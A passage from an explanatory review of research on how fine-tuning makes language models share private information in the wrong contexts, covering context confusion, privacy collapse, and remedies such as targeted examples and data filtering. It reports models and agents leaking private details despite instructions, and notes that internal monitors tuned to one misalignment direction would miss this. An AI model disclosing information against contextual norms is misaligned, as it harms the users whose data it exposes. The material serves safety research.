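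That intervention also made the models learn somewhat less. The average loss on the training answers fell from 3.99 to 1.32, whereas ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 0.94, so weaker learning may account for part of the benefit. The researchers wrote the test questions as counterparts to the training questions, which makes a large overlap likely. A customer's data might overlap less with the questions that matter.

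The internal directions for the misaligned behaviour in the three subjects were almost at right angles to one another. Earlier work on emergent misalignment, by contrast, found similarities above 0.8 between models trained on different harmful datasets. A monitor that looks for a single direction of general misbehaviour would therefore probably miss context confusion.

### General and targeted remedies

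Adding general safety data to a customer's examples, a common precaution, did not reliably help here. The researchers mixed 500 to 4,000 safe answers on a wide range of harms into the 1,000 research-data examples. Misalignment on privacy remained high even with 4,000, and more data did not steadily lower it. A separate set of 2,483 safety examples, apparently the one that nearly eliminated harmful answers on standard tests in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, did not solve the problem either. Results improved modestly in a few other cases, such as the Qwen models on gender equality.

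Small amounts of data from the affected subject worked much better. Adding 50 good answers to questions about user privacy brought misalignment on other privacy questions back to its original rate. For gender equality, 25 examples were enough. For physical safety, it took 50 for the Qwen models and 10 for the Llama models, whose original rates were already high. This fits the interference account, since examples that share representations with the affected questions can correct the answers directly.

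Placing 2 to 32 good examples in the prompt before each question also worked, without changing the weights. This almost eliminated the misalignment, except for Llama 3 8B on gender equality. A general instruction to distinguish carefully between contexts was much less effective. It lowered misalignment on privacy by at most six percentage points and sometimes raised it on the other subjects.

These remedies require someone to know which setting is at risk. The developer of a wildlife database might not think to add examples about smart homes. The researchers tested the repaired models only on questions where the trained advice was wrong. They didn't check whether the models still recommended keeping research data, so a repair could also have removed that advice where it was right.

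Goel and colleagues tried to reduce the damage without knowing which setting was affected. They scored every training example by how far its internal representation pointed away from the privacy direction. The worst-scoring examples included emotional conversations in which the assistant sympathised with the user. Removing the worst-scoring tenth of the conversations about feelings reduced the fall in GPT-4o-mini's PrivacyLens score from 24.3% to 14.9%, and in GPT-4.1-mini's from 20.4% to 11.1%. They don't report removing a random tenth for comparison, so it isn't clear how much the choice of examples mattered.

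Diluting the proactive office data with control data was less effective than including 50 targeted examples among 1,000 in the context-confusion experiment. GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 98.1% with proactive data alone, 82.0% when a quarter of the mixture was control data, and 65.0% when half was. In the context-confusion experiment, the good and bad advice concerned different subjects, so the model could learn both. The proactive and control answers dealt with the same kinds of office request, so nothing in the request indicated when the model should ask.

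Training a model directly on which details suit which setting can make it follow these norms much more reliably before any later fine-tuning. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a model handles a growing number of tasks for the same user, and a detail that is proper in one task may be improper in another. After 48 tasks, the original model had violated the norms for about 26% of details at some point. Training aimed at contextual integrity kept this below 5%. The result doesn't show whether the improvement would survive a customer's fine-tuning, but such training examples could serve as targeted replay data.

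### A new habit or a lost boundary

Goel and colleagues write that their models lose the ability to reason about privacy norms. The models may instead still recognise the boundary but have learned a habit that overrides it. The context confusion paper favours transferred behaviour as an explanation for its own results and suggests that privacy collapse may be a special case. The difference matters for repair, because a developer could remove a habit but would have to reteach a lost boundary.

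A version of the toy gate shows why the published rates don't settle this. Suppose the log-odds of sharing are 2 when sharing is proper and −3 when it is improper, because the model has learned a restraint that lowers them by 5. A new habit might add 3 to the log-odds in both cases, or forgetting might shrink the restraint from 5 to 2.

| Change | Shares when proper | Shares when improper |
|---|---|---|
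| None | 88% | 5% |
| New habit of sharing | 99% | 50% |
| Weaker restraint | 88% | 50% |

The two changes have the same effect on improper sharing. Only the rate of proper sharing differs, and neither study reports that rate before and after fine-tuning. Even when a test measures it, the rate may already be too close to 100% for a further rise to be easily seen. A better measure might be how many optional details the model volunteers to a suitable recipient, since a habit of sharing should raise this number but a weaker restraint wouldn't necessarily.

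The evidence suggests that context confusion is more a habit than a lost ability. The smart-home answer recommended keeping timestamps and calibration data with the recordings, just as the wildlife answer had. Good examples in the prompt restored proper behaviour without changing the weights, so the models must have kept most of what they needed for it.

The privacy-collapse results are harder to interpret. The small effect of school mathematics is evidence against simple forgetting, but mathematics problems have little in common with requests to share information, so training on them should cause little interference even if forgetting were the cause. In another experiment, the model behaved proactively when a deployment tag began the prompt and respected privacy otherwise, so one set of weights can evidently hold both the habit and the norm. But the training data for that experiment included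 control answers, which may have preserved the norm. The losses after training on control data alone are perhaps the best sign of real forgetting, because those examples trained the models to ask before using information.

Goel and colleagues also placed 32 to 256 examples of proactive help in the prompt and found no significant loss of privacy. They take this as evidence that the collapse requires a change to the weights. But prompts can weaken privacy in other ways. In *Got a Secret?* (2026), agents on a simulated social network leaked more and more private information over 25 turns despite instructions not to, especially in communities where people talked about themselves.

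A model can also represent a norm internally but fail to follow it, even without any fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of four models. It separated proper from improper information flows almost perfectly on examples they had written, but on an outside benchmark it reached at most 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, leaked private information in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenarios and followed the norm in the rest. Half of the scenarios called for sharing. If only improper sharing counts as a leak, the model leaked in 85 of the 100 scenarios where it should have kept the information private. A model that leaks has therefore not necessarily lost its internal representation of the norm.

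An experiment to separate the two explanations could start with pairs of requests that differ only in the recipient or one other parameter of the information flow. The next step would be to measure how often the model shares the detail for each request, before and after fine-tuning. Half of the yes-or-no questions would ask whether the model should withhold the detail, so that a tendency to answer yes would not be mistaken for a willingness to share.

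The researchers could then use the same pairs to take measurements inside the model. If a classifier like Wang and colleagues' still separated proper from improper flows after fine-tuning, the model would have kept the information. To test whether the model could still act on it, the researchers could borrow an edit from Palit and colleagues, who restored hidden facts by removing the strongest direction from each weight update. Removing a random direction of the same size did not restore them. If the edit stopped improper sharing but left proper sharing alone, a shared shift had probably hidden the boundary. The edit also removes some of what the model has just learned, so the comparison would need models that had learned the customer's task equally well.

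Researchers could also use brief retraining as a test, as Zheng and colleagues did with facts. They would retrain the model on a few norms about medical records, then test it on norms about money, family and work. If those norms returned too, the model had probably kept them. But a few medical examples might make any model more cautious about everything, so the researchers would need to give the same retraining to a model that had never learned such norms and compare the two. For the same reason, they would need to check that the retrained model still told the specialist everything necessary.
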